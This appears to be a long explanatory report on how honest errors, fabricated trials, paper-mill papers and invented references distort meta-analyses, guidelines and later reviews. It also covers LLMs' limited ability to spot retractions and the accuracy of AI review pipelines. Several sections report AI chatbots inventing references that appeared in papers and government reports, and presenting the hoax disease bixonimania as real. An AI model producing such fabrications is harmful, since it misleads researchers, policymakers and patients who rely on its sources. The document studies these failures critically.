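Honest mistakes can do as much damage as fabrication. *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) describes a small trial of resistance training for depression in older adults. Every table in the trial's paper labels standard errors as standard deviations. With 15 to 17 people per group, anyone who trusts the label will calculate an effect about four times too large. Of the 24 meta-analyses that Jané and Mvududu found, 19 used an inflated value for the trial. An AI system that copied the table perfectly would make the same error. Cochrane uses the broader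 term "problematic studies" for studies that raise serious questions about the trustworthiness of their data or findings, whether or not anyone cheated.

### Why risk-of-bias assessment misses an invented trial

Reviewers assessing risk of bias assume that the study took place as described and take most of their information from the paper. Someone who invented a 400-patient trial could write that a computer generated the random sequence, that an independent pharmacy prepared identical capsules and that every patient completed the study. Reviewers who followed the assessment instructions correctly would rate the trial at low risk of bias.

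Honest trials often look worse than fabricated ones. Suppose 15% of the patients in trial B dropped out, and the reviewers rate it at high risk of bias. If they then use the common test of repeating the analysis with only the low-risk trials, they will remove B and keep G. The pooled estimate will rise from 1.8 to 2.09 (0.91 to 3.27), further from the truth.

Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), in *INSPECT-SR*, note that risk-of-bias tools were not built to detect such problems and don't appear to detect them in practice. They argue for a separate trustworthiness assessment to check whether the study took place and whether its data are real. An LLM that rates risk of bias reads the same methods section as a person, so it would presumably give trial G the same good rating.

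### Retracted trials in meta-analyses

The best evidence on how much untrustworthy trials distort reviews comes from retracted trials. The VITALITY study, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials. Of these, 312 had contributed data to meta-analyses in 847 systematic reviews. The team reproduced 3,902 of the meta-analyses from the published data, then removed the retracted trials and pooled the remaining trials again.

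| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Statistical significance | 16.0% (14.2% to 17.9%) |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% (13.5% to 17.9%) |
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% (6.8% to 10.1%) |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% (2.5% to 5.2%) |

These shares apply only to meta-analyses that contained a retracted trial. The typical one had a single retracted trial, which made up about a sixth of its studies. But in one comparison of droperidol and granisetron for nausea after surgery, 16 of the 19 trials were later retracted. All 19 together showed a 36% higher risk of nausea with droperidol, while the remaining three showed no clear difference. In 5% of the eligible meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted.

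These figures probably measure more than the damage done by fake data. About 71% of the retractions involved a problem with the data. Significance changed in 15.7% of the meta-analyses affected by those trials and in 16.0% of those affected by trials retracted for other reasons. This similarity suggests that many of the changes came simply from removing a trial from a small meta-analysis. Xu and colleagues also found that results changed more often when there were fewer studies. They did not remove sound trials at random for comparison, so the extra harm from false data remains unclear.

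About 38% of the 847 reviews came out after a journal had already retracted at least one of their trials, so checking the included studies against a retraction database would have caught those retracted trials. The other 62% came out before any of the retractions, when the same check would have found nothing. The median delay between a trial's publication and its retraction was 21 months, and many untrustworthy trials are never retracted.

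### Formulaic papers from a public dataset

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews, examines and tests about 10,000 people in the United States in each two-year cycle. Anyone can download the data, and free software can load hundreds of variables straight into an analysis program. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) searched for papers that used NHANES to link one predictor to one health condition. It found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

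The trouble with such papers is the number of links that nobody reports. If researchers test 100 predictors that have no connection with depression, about five will appear statistically significant by chance. Each can become a paper that mentions no other test. Suchak and colleagues collected 28 papers that each linked a different predictor or measure to depression, and adjusted their p-values as if one team had run all 28 tests. The method they used, Benjamini-Yekutieli, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and by a further safety factor (3.93 for 28 tests), then divides by the p-value's rank from smallest to largest. For the result ranked fifteenth, with a p-value of 0.008:

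- adjusted p-value = 0.008 × 28 × 3.93 / 15 = 0.059

This is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only 13 of the 28 links stayed significant. The right number of tests to correct for is debatable and could be far higher than 28, because failed tests are rarely published. The correction shows that the evidence for the other 15 links is weaker than each paper suggested, not that the links are false.

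Many papers also used only some of the available years, often without explanation. Of 14 papers about one blood marker of inflammation, ten left out years for which NHANES had data. Two of them examined the marker's link with diabetes, one using 2003 to 2018 and the other 2017 to 2020, although data were available from 1999. A meta-analysis that included both would count some of the same people twice, much as *AutoSynthesis* apparently counted three experiments twice. This would happen even if an AI reviewer extracted every number correctly, and a check for invented patients would miss it because the patients are real.

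Suchak and colleagues can't tell which of the papers came from paper mills. Small groups of real researchers could also produce them quickly with AI. When a review pools the results, the papers' origin matters less than their selective testing.

### Cancer papers that resemble paper-mill products

Scancar, Byrne and colleagues published a much larger screen in January 2026, *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*. They trained BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model, on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill papers and an equal number of presumably genuine ones. They then applied it to 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245 (9.87%). The flagged share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s.

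A flag means that the wording resembles that of retracted paper-mill papers. It doesn't show that a paper mill wrote the paper, and the error rate depends on which test set is used:

| | Retraction Watch papers | Papers listed by image-integrity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Paper-mill papers correctly flagged (sensitivity) | 87% | 87% |
| Genuine papers correctly left alone (specificity) | 96% | 99% |

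Scancar and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the flags would be wrong if 10% of cancer papers came from paper mills. Another way to estimate this is to work backwards from the share that the model flagged. If p is the true share of paper-mill papers:

- share flagged = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

With the unrounded error rates from the first test set, p is about 7%, and 41% of the flags (about 108,000 papers) are false. With the rates from the second, p is about 10%, and 8% of the flags (about 21,000 papers) are false. A difference of three or four percentage points in specificity changes the number of wrongly flagged papers fivefold.

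The real number could be even higher, because the genuine papers in the tests came mostly from leading journals or from places with few or no recorded paper-mill retractions, such as Sweden, Norway and Taiwan. The model flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions, but the tests included too few ordinary genuine papers from China to show how often it wrongly flags them. Scancar and colleagues point out that 90% of the paper-mill papers it missed were also from China, which suggests that it doesn't simply flag everything written there. This is some reassurance, but the paper-mill papers it missed are weak evidence of how it treats genuine ones.

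The screen also excluded clinical trials, because paper mills probably use different templates for them. The 9.87% figure therefore does not estimate the share of fake trials in a typical meta-analysis.

### Ivermectin

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several meta-analyses suggested that ivermectin, a drug for parasites, greatly reduced deaths. Some of the trials behind that result turned out to be unreliable. The best known was a preprint from Benha University in Egypt, which the server withdrew in July 2021. The preprint described an ordinary randomised trial, but its patient-level data contained records that appeared to be copies of other patients' records, and some deaths dated from before the trial had started.

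That year in *Nature Medicine*, five researchers who had investigated the ivermectin trials argued that meta-analyses based only on summary data are inherently unreliable. Most reviewers see only a table of averages, which can look normal even when the underlying data are impossible.

A Cochrane team took a different approach because it didn't have raw data for every trial. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team checked each trial before deciding whether to include it. The team checked whether the trial had been retracted, was registered before it began, had ethics approval and was adequately reported, and whether its author group and results were plausible. In the first update of the review, the team excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials. The remaining trials showed no clear effect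 on deaths, and later high-quality trials found modest benefits or none.

The case shows that the apparent benefit depended heavily on trials that failed basic checks. Mo and colleagues present it as a demonstration of how fraudulent trials distort meta-analyses, but it is weaker evidence than that because a real trial can fail some of these checks. A team that registers its trial late, for example, may still have treated every patient it reports.

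Raw data can reveal many more problems than a published paper. Mo and colleagues cite an audit by the journal *Anaesthesia* of 153 trials for which editors had patient-level data. The editors found false data in 44% of the trials and judged 26% to be fabricated. These figures can't be applied to published trials in general, because the audit covered submitted manuscripts and the trials with available data may not have been typical.

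### INSPECT-SR

Reviewers used to improvise such checks. INSPECT-SR, which *The BMJ* published on 24 September 2026, is an attempt to standardise them. Cochrane's *New tool helps researchers spot problematic trials before they distort evidence* reports that more than 150 experts contributed to it and that Cochrane has endorsed it for its own reviews. It has 21 checks in four domains:

| Domain | Checks | Examples of warning signs |
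|---|---|---|
| Post-publication notices | 3 | The journal has retracted the trial, or other papers by the same team |
| Conduct, governance and transparency | 5 | The team registered the trial late, or recruited patients implausibly fast |
| Text and figures | 2 | A table also appears in another paper, or an image shows signs of manipulation |
| Results | 11 | Patients fall outside the eligibility criteria, or a reported average is impossible |

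Two reviewers should work through the checks independently before they assess risk of bias or extract data. They rate each domain as raising no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. The overall rating should normally be at least as severe as the worst domain rating. Reviewers exclude trials with serious concerns and run the analysis with and without those that raise some concerns.

The tool has no scoring formula. A single warning sign doesn't automatically disqualify a trial, although a retraction usually would. Teams have to use their judgement, so two of them could reach different conclusions about the same trial. Wilkinson and colleagues stress that the tool isn't a test for fraud, because an honest error can make a trial just as unreliable.

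The main practical drawback is the time required. Forty people who tried a draft version took a median of 45 minutes per trial. At that rate, two assessors each checking the same 20 trials would spend 30 hours in total. First-time users are probably slower than experienced ones, and an assessor can stop as soon as a serious problem appears.

The tool's accuracy is harder to establish. Wilkinson and colleagues warn against testing it by whether it catches retracted trials and passes the others. Journals leave many unreliable trials in place, so a concern about an unretracted trial may be correct. Nobody therefore has a simple way to measure how many fabricated trials the tool misses or how many sound ones it excludes.

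### Averages that can't exist

One INSPECT-SR check is whether reported averages are mathematically possible. The best-known method, GRIM, works when every individual score is a whole number. The total is then also a whole number, so only certain averages can occur.

Suppose a paper reports that 25 patients rated their care from 1 to 5, with a mean of 3.35:

- implied total = 3.35 × 25 = 83.75, which isn't a whole number
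- nearest possible totals: 83 and 84
- possible means: 83/25 = 3.32 and 84/25 = 3.36

No set of 25 whole-number ratings gives a mean that rounds to 3.35. The paper may contain a typing error, the wrong number of patients or an invented result, and GRIM can't show which. A related test, GRIMMER, checks standard deviations in a similar way.

Jané and Mvududu used both tests on three papers from 2019 about exercise for depression in people with heart failure. Seven of the nine reported pairs of mean and standard deviation for the main outcome failed. The treatment effects were implausibly large, at about three standard deviations. The papers shared baseline data and results but listed three different ethics approvals, and none cited the others. Together these signs are much stronger evidence than a failed GRIM test alone. At least 17 meta-analyses and review articles had cited the results.

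GRIM can't detect anything in trial G, which reportedly had 200 patients per arm, because every mean reported to two decimal places is possible with 100 or more patients. The test also works best on averages that were made up directly, since averages calculated from a full spreadsheet of invented patients will pass.

The GRIM test can also flag a correct mean as impossible. If the 25 patients had each answered four questions and the paper averaged all 100 ratings, the ratings could total 335, giving a mean of 3.35. Hussey, Jung and Cummins (2026), in *Trustworthiness assessment tools must be trustworthy*, asked developers at a September 2026 meeting how their automated tools handled such averages. At least five groups were building tools that used GRIM. Most of the developers asked didn't know about the problem, and only one had explicitly allowed for it. Hussey and colleagues maintain their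 own GRIM software, so they have a stake in the matter, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

### What LLMs notice

Retractions are public, so an LLM might be expected to know about the famous ones. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. Journals had retracted all of them well before the models' training data ended.

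| Model | Retracted articles recognised |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) |

All three models gave the wrong answer for 125 of the 161 articles, so taking a vote among them would have helped very little. When a model recognised a retraction, its explanation was usually partly or completely wrong.

The models seemed to rely on a retraction notice in the text rather than on what they had learned in training. Three articles in a separate set of supposedly sound papers turned out to have "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and when given the full text, the models correctly identified them as retracted in eight of nine attempts. This matters for automated reviews because a system may download a copy that predates the label. Ordinary software can catch known retractions by looking up each paper in a retraction database, without relying on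 the LLM. Thelwall's results don't apply when a model searches the web.

Given the full text of sound articles, the models wrongly classified about one in 900 as retracted, counting only clear answers. But when Thelwall asked whether the articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, GPT OSS reported such errors in more than 90% of the papers from six of the eight journals, and Gemma in at least 97% from every journal. Thelwall checked some of these claims in 30 articles and found only two plausible cases. A reviewer who used such answers to detect bad trials would learn almost nothing, because the models flagged nearly every article. Newer models may be more discriminating.

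Markovic, Indukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Authoring and Management of Transparent Research Integrity Assessments*, give an LLM a narrower job. Their tool, INSPECT-AI, helps a person complete some of the INSPECT-SR checks:

1. An LLM (Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) finds details in the paper, such as the registration number and the date when recruitment began, and explains where each came from.
2. Software looks up the paper in databases of retractions and online criticism, and the trial in registries.
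3. Fixed rules compare the facts. If the registration date is later than the start of recruitment, for instance, the tool suggests a concern.
4. A person accepts, changes or rejects each suggestion.

Thirteen volunteers tried the tool on 69 papers in late 2025. About half called it easy to use and none called it difficult. The pilot didn't test whether the tool's suggestions were right. The design is sensible because the LLM only has to find facts that a person can verify, not judge whether a trial is fake. But a careful fabricator can register a trial on time and report consistent dates, so trial G could pass all of these checks.

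### Screening at scale and false accusations

The main argument for automating integrity checks is that it would save labour. Few review teams will spend 30 extra hours looking for fraud they don't expect to find, and many of the checks are mechanical. Markovic and colleagues cite Cochrane reviewers who removed 25% of their trials after applying an integrity checklist and had to update the findings of a third of their reviews. If software could do most of the searching, such checks could become routine.

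Mo and colleagues propose a staged process. Software would first check every study for retractions, missing registrations and odd text, images or numbers. It would then compare each trial's registration with its paper. People would apply INSPECT-SR first to the trials that raised concerns, and save the most laborious statistical checks for those still in doubt. This would save time, but a well-made fabrication could pass the early stages and never get a closer look. Paper mills can also adapt by running the same tests on their own papers before submitting them.

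False alarms become a serious problem when software runs many checks on many papers. A tool that wrongly flags 5% of sound trials has a 64% chance of flagging at least one in a review of 20 sound trials (1 − 0.95²⁰). Colleagues or employers may then wrongly suspect that trial's researchers of misconduct. Signals based on an author's country, institution or past co-authors are especially unfair, because honest researchers can't do much about them. Three journals already use Scancar and colleagues' model to screen submitted cancer papers. People make the final decisions, and the journals never reject a paper because of a flag alone. But the journals don't tell authors about flags, in case paper mills learn from them, so honest authors can't dispute them.

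Wrongly flagging a genuine trial as fabricated can also make the review wrong. If a tool flagged trial D from the original five-trial example and the pipeline dropped it automatically, the review would report a benefit that the full evidence doesn't support, just as it did when the pipeline couldn't download D's PDF. Running the analysis with and without the flagged trial would at least show readers that the conclusion depends on it.

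## How errors spread into guidelines, policy and later reviews

Adding the invented trial G to the five-trial example raised the pooled estimate from 1.0 to 1.8, so the review reported a clear benefit. Suppose a guideline panel recommends the treatment based on that review. Hospitals follow the guideline, insurers pay for the treatment, and a chatbot that searches the web tells patients that experts advise it. The panel, hospitals, insurers, chatbot and patients now all rely on trial G, though few of them will see its paper.

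The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* lists drug prescribing, vaccine mandates and environmental policy among the decisions that depend on systematic reviews. Correct findings spread in the same ways as errors. When the article's writer asked Elicit, an AI research tool, whether vaccines cause autism, it answered each time that studies had consistently found no link.

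### Spread, feedback loops and model collapse

In the trial G example, the error has passed only from earlier documents to later ones, each repeating the one before it. The evidence still consists of six trials, and anyone who follows the citations back far enough will reach trial G.

In a feedback loop, an output returns as an input and counts as fresh support. Suppose an AI pipeline reviews the treatment again a year later. It finds the six trial papers and also the first review, and it mistakenly enters that review's pooled estimate as a seventh study. The first review has a weight of 3.75, the same as the six trials combined:

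- total weight = 3.75 + 3.75 = 7.5
- pooled estimate = 1.8, as before
- SE = 1/√7.5 = 0.37, down from 0.52
- 95% confidence interval = 1.08 to 2.52, instead of 0.79 to 2.81

The new review looks more certain although it adds no new patients. The trials also seem to agree better, with I² falling from 50% to 41%, because the extra "study" exactly matches the average. A third review that added both earlier reviews to the six trials would report an interval of 1.29 to 2.31.

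Evidence can be double-counted even when no calculation includes it twice. If two reviews pool the same six trials and agree, a guideline panel may treat the second as independent confirmation of the first. Similarly, a chatbot can treat ten web pages that all repeat one guideline as ten independent sources.

Model collapse is a separate problem that arises when developers train a model mostly on text from earlier models. Rare words and facts tend to drop out, and the output becomes more uniform with each generation. This can happen even if the training text contains no false claims. A feedback loop in the evidence can form without any training, because a review pipeline fetches its papers each time it runs.

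### An authorship-for-sale network in guidelines and patents

In 2019, papers began to appear whose authors listed the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network as an affiliation. The network was a scheme for selling authorship, not a real group of scientists, according to Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026).

*Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research* (McIntosh, 2026) followed nearly 2,000 publications connected with the scheme. Clinical guidelines had cited 12 of them, policy documents 57 and patents 480. These are counts of cited papers, so they don't show how many guidelines cited them.

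It is also unclear how closely all these publications were tied to the scheme. Retraction Watch describes them as papers with at least one author who listed the network. But an earlier study, *Beyond Retractions* (McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre, 2026), found only 120 publications that named the network as an affiliation or funder, or in the acknowledgements. The difference may arise because the larger set includes other work by the same authors, some of which may be sound.

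A citation in a guideline shows that the guideline's writers, or their software, found the paper and included it. The recommendations may not depend on the paper, since guidelines also cite papers for background or to criticise them. The paper's findings may still be true, because people can buy a place on the author list of a real study. To find out whether one of the 12 papers did harm, someone would have to identify the recommendation it supports and check whether that recommendation would still be justified without it.

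Citation counts can understate a scheme's influence. A guideline based on a systematic review of 20 trials may cite only the review. A Pharmakon paper among those trials could then affect the guideline without appearing in its reference list.

Checking for retractions would have caught very few of the network's papers, because journals had retracted only three by September 2025, according to the research software company Digital Science (2025). Of the 278 authors McIntosh traced, over 90% kept publishing after the scheme was exposed in 2022, adding papers that future reviews could include, and 23% had links to a grant.

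### Invented references

A Pharmakon paper at least exists, so a suspicious reader can open it. An invented reference names a paper that nobody wrote. In May 2026, *The Lancet* published a large audit of such references by Topaz, Roguin and colleagues. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method:

1. Software collected 126 million references from 2.5 million papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles.
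2. For the 97.1 million references it could verify, it fetched the database record for the reference's identifier and compared the record with the details in the reference.
3. It looked up the remaining mismatches in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If none of them had the paper, it classified the reference as fabricated.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one. The share rose to one in 458 by 2025 and to one in 277 for papers published between 1 January and 18 February 2026. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026.

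Review articles, which include informal overviews as well as systematic reviews, had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, 57% more than the 10.6 in other papers. Reviews also have longer reference lists, so although they contain more fabricated references per paper, any single reference may be no more likely to be fake.

At the time of the audit, publishers had not corrected, retracted or taken any other action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. They had acted on about 45 papers. Publishers had had little time to act on the newest papers, but some of the others had been in print for two or three years.

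The audit may have overcounted some fabricated references and missed others. Its precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references may be real. The researchers also did not measure recall, and they left out references without PubMed identifiers, as Practical Neurology notes. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit probably missed many. *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy and research integrity, told Retraction Watch that the findings were serious but that the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods.

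Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated far higher numbers with a different method. They checked references against known titles, treated the share without a match before LLMs were widely used as the normal rate of typing and database errors, and counted any later excess as invented. For PubMed Central, they estimated 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. This method can't identify which references are fake, and the excess could include mismatches from some other new source. But the excess rose most in fields that use LLMs heavily, which supports their interpretation.

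Neither study proves that an LLM wrote any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues also mention paper mills and changes in which journals PubMed Central indexes as possible causes of the rise. Even authors who check their references can miss an invented one. Topaz told a Chinese journalist that an AI chatbot had added an invented reference to one of his own commentaries. He had checked the references himself, but the journal's editor was the one who questioned it, according to 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机*.

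An invented reference has no patients or results, so it usually can't enter a meta-analysis directly. It is more likely to do harm through the claims it is cited to support. If a paper states that "two earlier trials found fewer deaths" and one of them doesn't exist, a guideline panel may repeat the sentence. Columbia Nursing quotes Topaz as saying that some of the fabricated references already appear in systematic reviews. His team did not track patients, so the audit did not measure harm to them.

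Invented references can also become harder to detect as they spread. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. This is a sensible way to avoid flagging obscure books and reports, but a fake reference passes once enough authors have copied it, because the copies count as evidence that the paper exists. Checking that a reference's link works can also miss fakes. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), a later study by Topaz's group, reports that the identifiers on invented references in the audit led to real but unrelated papers.

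### Nonexistent studies in policy documents

In May 2025, the US government's Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission published a report on chronic disease in children. A week later, Kennard and Manto (2025), in *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies*, revealed that it cited papers that don't exist. There were seven among its 522 references. Similar problems have turned up in other policy documents:

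| Document | Problem | Evidence that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|
| MAHA report, May 2025 | Seven references to nonexistent studies | Some web addresses contained a tag associated with OpenAI's tools. The White House declined to comment |
| World Bank paper on obesity trends, 2025 | At least 14 fake references | The references fit the pattern of LLM errors, which is weak evidence on its own |
| South Africa's AI policy, 2026 | Fake references | A press headline states that the government used AI to write the policy |

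CSPI, a US consumer advocacy group, describes the tag in the MAHA report's references. The tag is fairly strong evidence that someone copied those references from an OpenAI product, but it doesn't show whether AI wrote any of the report's arguments. Retraction Watch reported the World Bank case. The South African headline, by Herrera in The Next Web, appears in the reference list of *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), a paper on how false data could corrupt AI systems.

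The White House called the MAHA errors "formatting issues" and replaced all seven references on the day the story appeared. Two of the replacements were real studies by the authors named in the original references, and the other five were completely different sources. Whoever chose those five was looking for support for a report that was already written, whereas a systematic review gathers the evidence before drawing conclusions.

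The lung specialist Harold Farber told NOTUS, the news outlet that broke the story, that he hadn't written the study listed under his name. He said that similar research he had done wouldn't have justified the report's conclusion either. It covered one insurance programme in Texas from 2011 to 2015, while the report was describing national care in 2025. A real reference that doesn't support its claim is harder to catch than an invented one, because software can confirm that the paper exists. Commenting on the *Lancet* audit, Mohammad Hosseini, a research ethicist at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased AI citations of real work are the bigger problem, and that nobody can yet detect them well.

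These three documents show that fake references can get through a government's or international body's own checks. However, they were not systematic reviews, and none of the reports about them describes an error that reached a law or treatment.

### Bixonimania

In early 2024, the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team at the University of Gothenburg invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They wanted to show students how false information gets into LLMs. They published two blog posts and two preprints under an invented lead author, whose surname roughly means "loser". In the acknowledgements they thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and in one paper they wrote that it was made up.

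Chatbots soon described the condition as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "intriguing and relatively rare" and Google's Gemini explained its cause. One of the two preprints wasn't posted until 6 May, so those first answers must have come from the blog posts or the other preprint. When Osmanovic Thunström described only her symptoms, the chatbots suggested ordinary causes such as allergies first and bixonimania near the end.

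*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the preprints as genuine in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, which later retracted their paper. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said the *Cureus* paper made the chatbots treat the condition as more real because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it.

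If she is right, this is close to a full feedback loop. The *Cureus* paper had no independent evidence for the condition, yet it seems to have counted as a second and better source. But she was describing what she saw, not a controlled comparison, and the chatbots were changing over the same period. It is also unclear how the three researchers found the preprints. If a chatbot had suggested the condition to them, its own output would have become evidence for its later answers.

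An automated review could plausibly have included the May preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), whose three authors are invented. Its abstract describes a randomised trial with 50 participants, four weeks of exposure and a control group, which is what a screener looks for. The clearest signs of the hoax were in the full text. The abstract gives the wavelength of its "blue" light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red, but a screener checking eligibility has no reason to look at that. The preprint server's notice is dated 10 April 2026, so the preprint was up for 23 months.

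### When copied errors multiply

A simple model shows when copied errors die out and when they multiply. Suppose that k later reviews use each erroneous review, that a share p of them copy the error, and that someone corrects a share c of those copies before anyone else uses them. Each error then produces R new ones:

- R = k × p × (1 − c)

Epidemiologists use the same reasoning for infections. If R is below 1, each generation of errors is smaller than the last, and the total, including the original, is 1/(1 − R). If R is above 1, each generation is larger than the last. The values below are invented to show the effect of each factor.

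| Situation | k | p | c | R | New errors in the third generation | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little copying, little correction | 10 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| More copying, a lot of correction | 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 |
| More copying, little correction | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.8 | Keeps growing |
| Little copying, but three times as many reviews | 30 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.35 | 2.5 | Keeps growing |

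The last row is the most relevant to automation. Each review is done as carefully as in the first row, but there are three times as many, which is enough to push R above 1. When a complete AI review costs about $20 and software can update it every month, k could rise much more than threefold.

Errors can't keep multiplying forever, because the number of reviews on any subject is limited. Most reviews have few successors, but a famous one may have hundreds, so a single error in one of those could matter more than the average R indicates. Late corrections also do less, because correcting the original after ten teams have used it leaves their copies of the error in place.

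### Do reviewers go back to the original studies?

There is good reason to think p is low, because systematic reviewers are supposed to extract data from the original papers, not from other people's reviews. If an earlier team misread trial A's result as 8 instead of 4, the next team will open trial A's paper and find 4, so the error won't spread to later reviews.

This objection is strong when the first review made the mistake and the later team starts from scratch. It is weaker when the first team missed a study. Teams that update a review often search only for records added since the last search, so they won't find an older study that the first search missed. A new team that starts from the earlier review's list of studies can miss the same study.

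Going back to the paper doesn't help when the paper itself is wrong. Every team that opens trial G's paper will find a benefit of 4 points. The 19 meta-analyses described in the previous section, which used an inflated value from one small trial of resistance training, could each have taken the error from the trial's mislabelled tables without copying from each other. The 312 retracted trials in the VITALITY study reached 847 reviews, and there too the fault was in the trials themselves. AI pipelines that share a model may also misread a paper in the same way, which would look like copying.

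Many AI pipelines, including meta-pipe, do return to the original studies. The loop stays open when a pipeline works in other ways:

- It can't get a trial's full text, and takes the result from an earlier review that is free to read.
- It answers from abstracts and web pages, where a trial, a review of that trial and a news story about the review can look like three sources.
- It relies on what the model learned in training, which may have come from a review or guideline instead of the trial.
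- It treats a review as a study. Comparing titles, as *AutoSynthesis* does to remove duplicates, would miss the overlap every time, because a review never has the same title as the trials inside it.

Paywalls make the first two more likely. The New Republic reports that AI review tools often draw only on freely available papers, and quotes the librarian Margaret Foster's warning that they give a "false sense that everything has been searched". Nobody knows how often any of this happens in finished reviews, so nobody can estimate p realistically. A pipeline could keep p low by recording, for every number, which document it came from and whether that document is the trial's own report.

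### Why so few errors get corrected

The other way to keep R low is to correct errors quickly, but the evidence on invented references suggests that journals seldom do. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 preprints that had unmatched references. They estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review and editing. This would imply a c of about 0.15, and R would then exceed 1 once each error produced 1.18 copies. If c were 0.016, the share of papers in the *Lancet* audit on which publishers had acted, 1.02 copies would be enough. Errors in systematic reviews may be corrected more or less often than this, but correction rates this low would barely slow their spread.

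Editors and researchers disagree about when a fabricated reference should lead to retraction. In a commentary published with the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of leading medical journals, argued for retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference. They expect this to make authors check more carefully. David Resnik, a research integrity specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision should depend on how much the paper's results rely on the reference. Topaz agrees with Resnik and considers a correction enough when the fabricated references are incidental. About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two.

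For a systematic review, the milder policy makes more sense, because retracting a sound trial over one bad reference in its introduction would remove real patients' data from every later meta-analysis. Retraction is easier to justify for a paper like the one on urinary surgery in the audit, in which 18 of 30 references were fake. Its authors evidently did not read what they cited, which is a good reason to doubt their data too.

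Topaz told 林 that the hardest task would be to clean up papers already in print. Checking millions of them would be expensive, no institution is responsible for doing it, and researchers gain little from correcting old work. Even when a journal corrects a review promptly, someone still has to find the guidelines that used it, work out whether their advice changes and persuade each panel to reopen the question. The chatbots and later reviews that drew on those guidelines would then need to be traced and corrected too.

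## What accuracy studies show about AI and human reviewers

AI pipelines could add errors to guidelines and later reviews, or remove some, depending on how their accuracy compares with that of the people they replace. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites methodological studies that found errors in about 15% of the data items people extract for systematic reviews. Most of these errors are minor, such as rounding mistakes, but some have real consequences.

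Extraction is only one source of problems. GRADE Working Group's *Is Your "Gold Standard" Truly Gold?* (2026) describes how Lesley Uttley and her team went through 485 articles published since 2000 and identified 67 problems that can undermine a systematic review. The list does not measure how often these problems occur.

Human reviews are also slow. A medical review typically takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic, and early in the COVID-19 pandemic even accelerated reviews were often out of date when they appeared. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane told the magazine that the current way of working is "not sustainable".

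### otto-SR and its human comparators

The best results for automation come from otto-SR, a system developed by Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for data extraction, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*. Both models are now old. The developers tested the system in four phases, which they describe in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*:

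| Phase | Material | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Screening | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | Sensitivity 96.7%, specificity 97.9% | Sensitivity 81.7%, specificity 98.1% |
| 2. Data extraction | 4,495 items from 495 studies in 7 reviews | 93.1% correct | 79.7% correct |
| 3. Risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | Agreement with the reference standard of 0.74 to 0.98 | Not compared |
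| 4. Updating | 12 Cochrane reviews, 146,276 records | 114 eligible studies | 64 eligible studies, found by the original authors |

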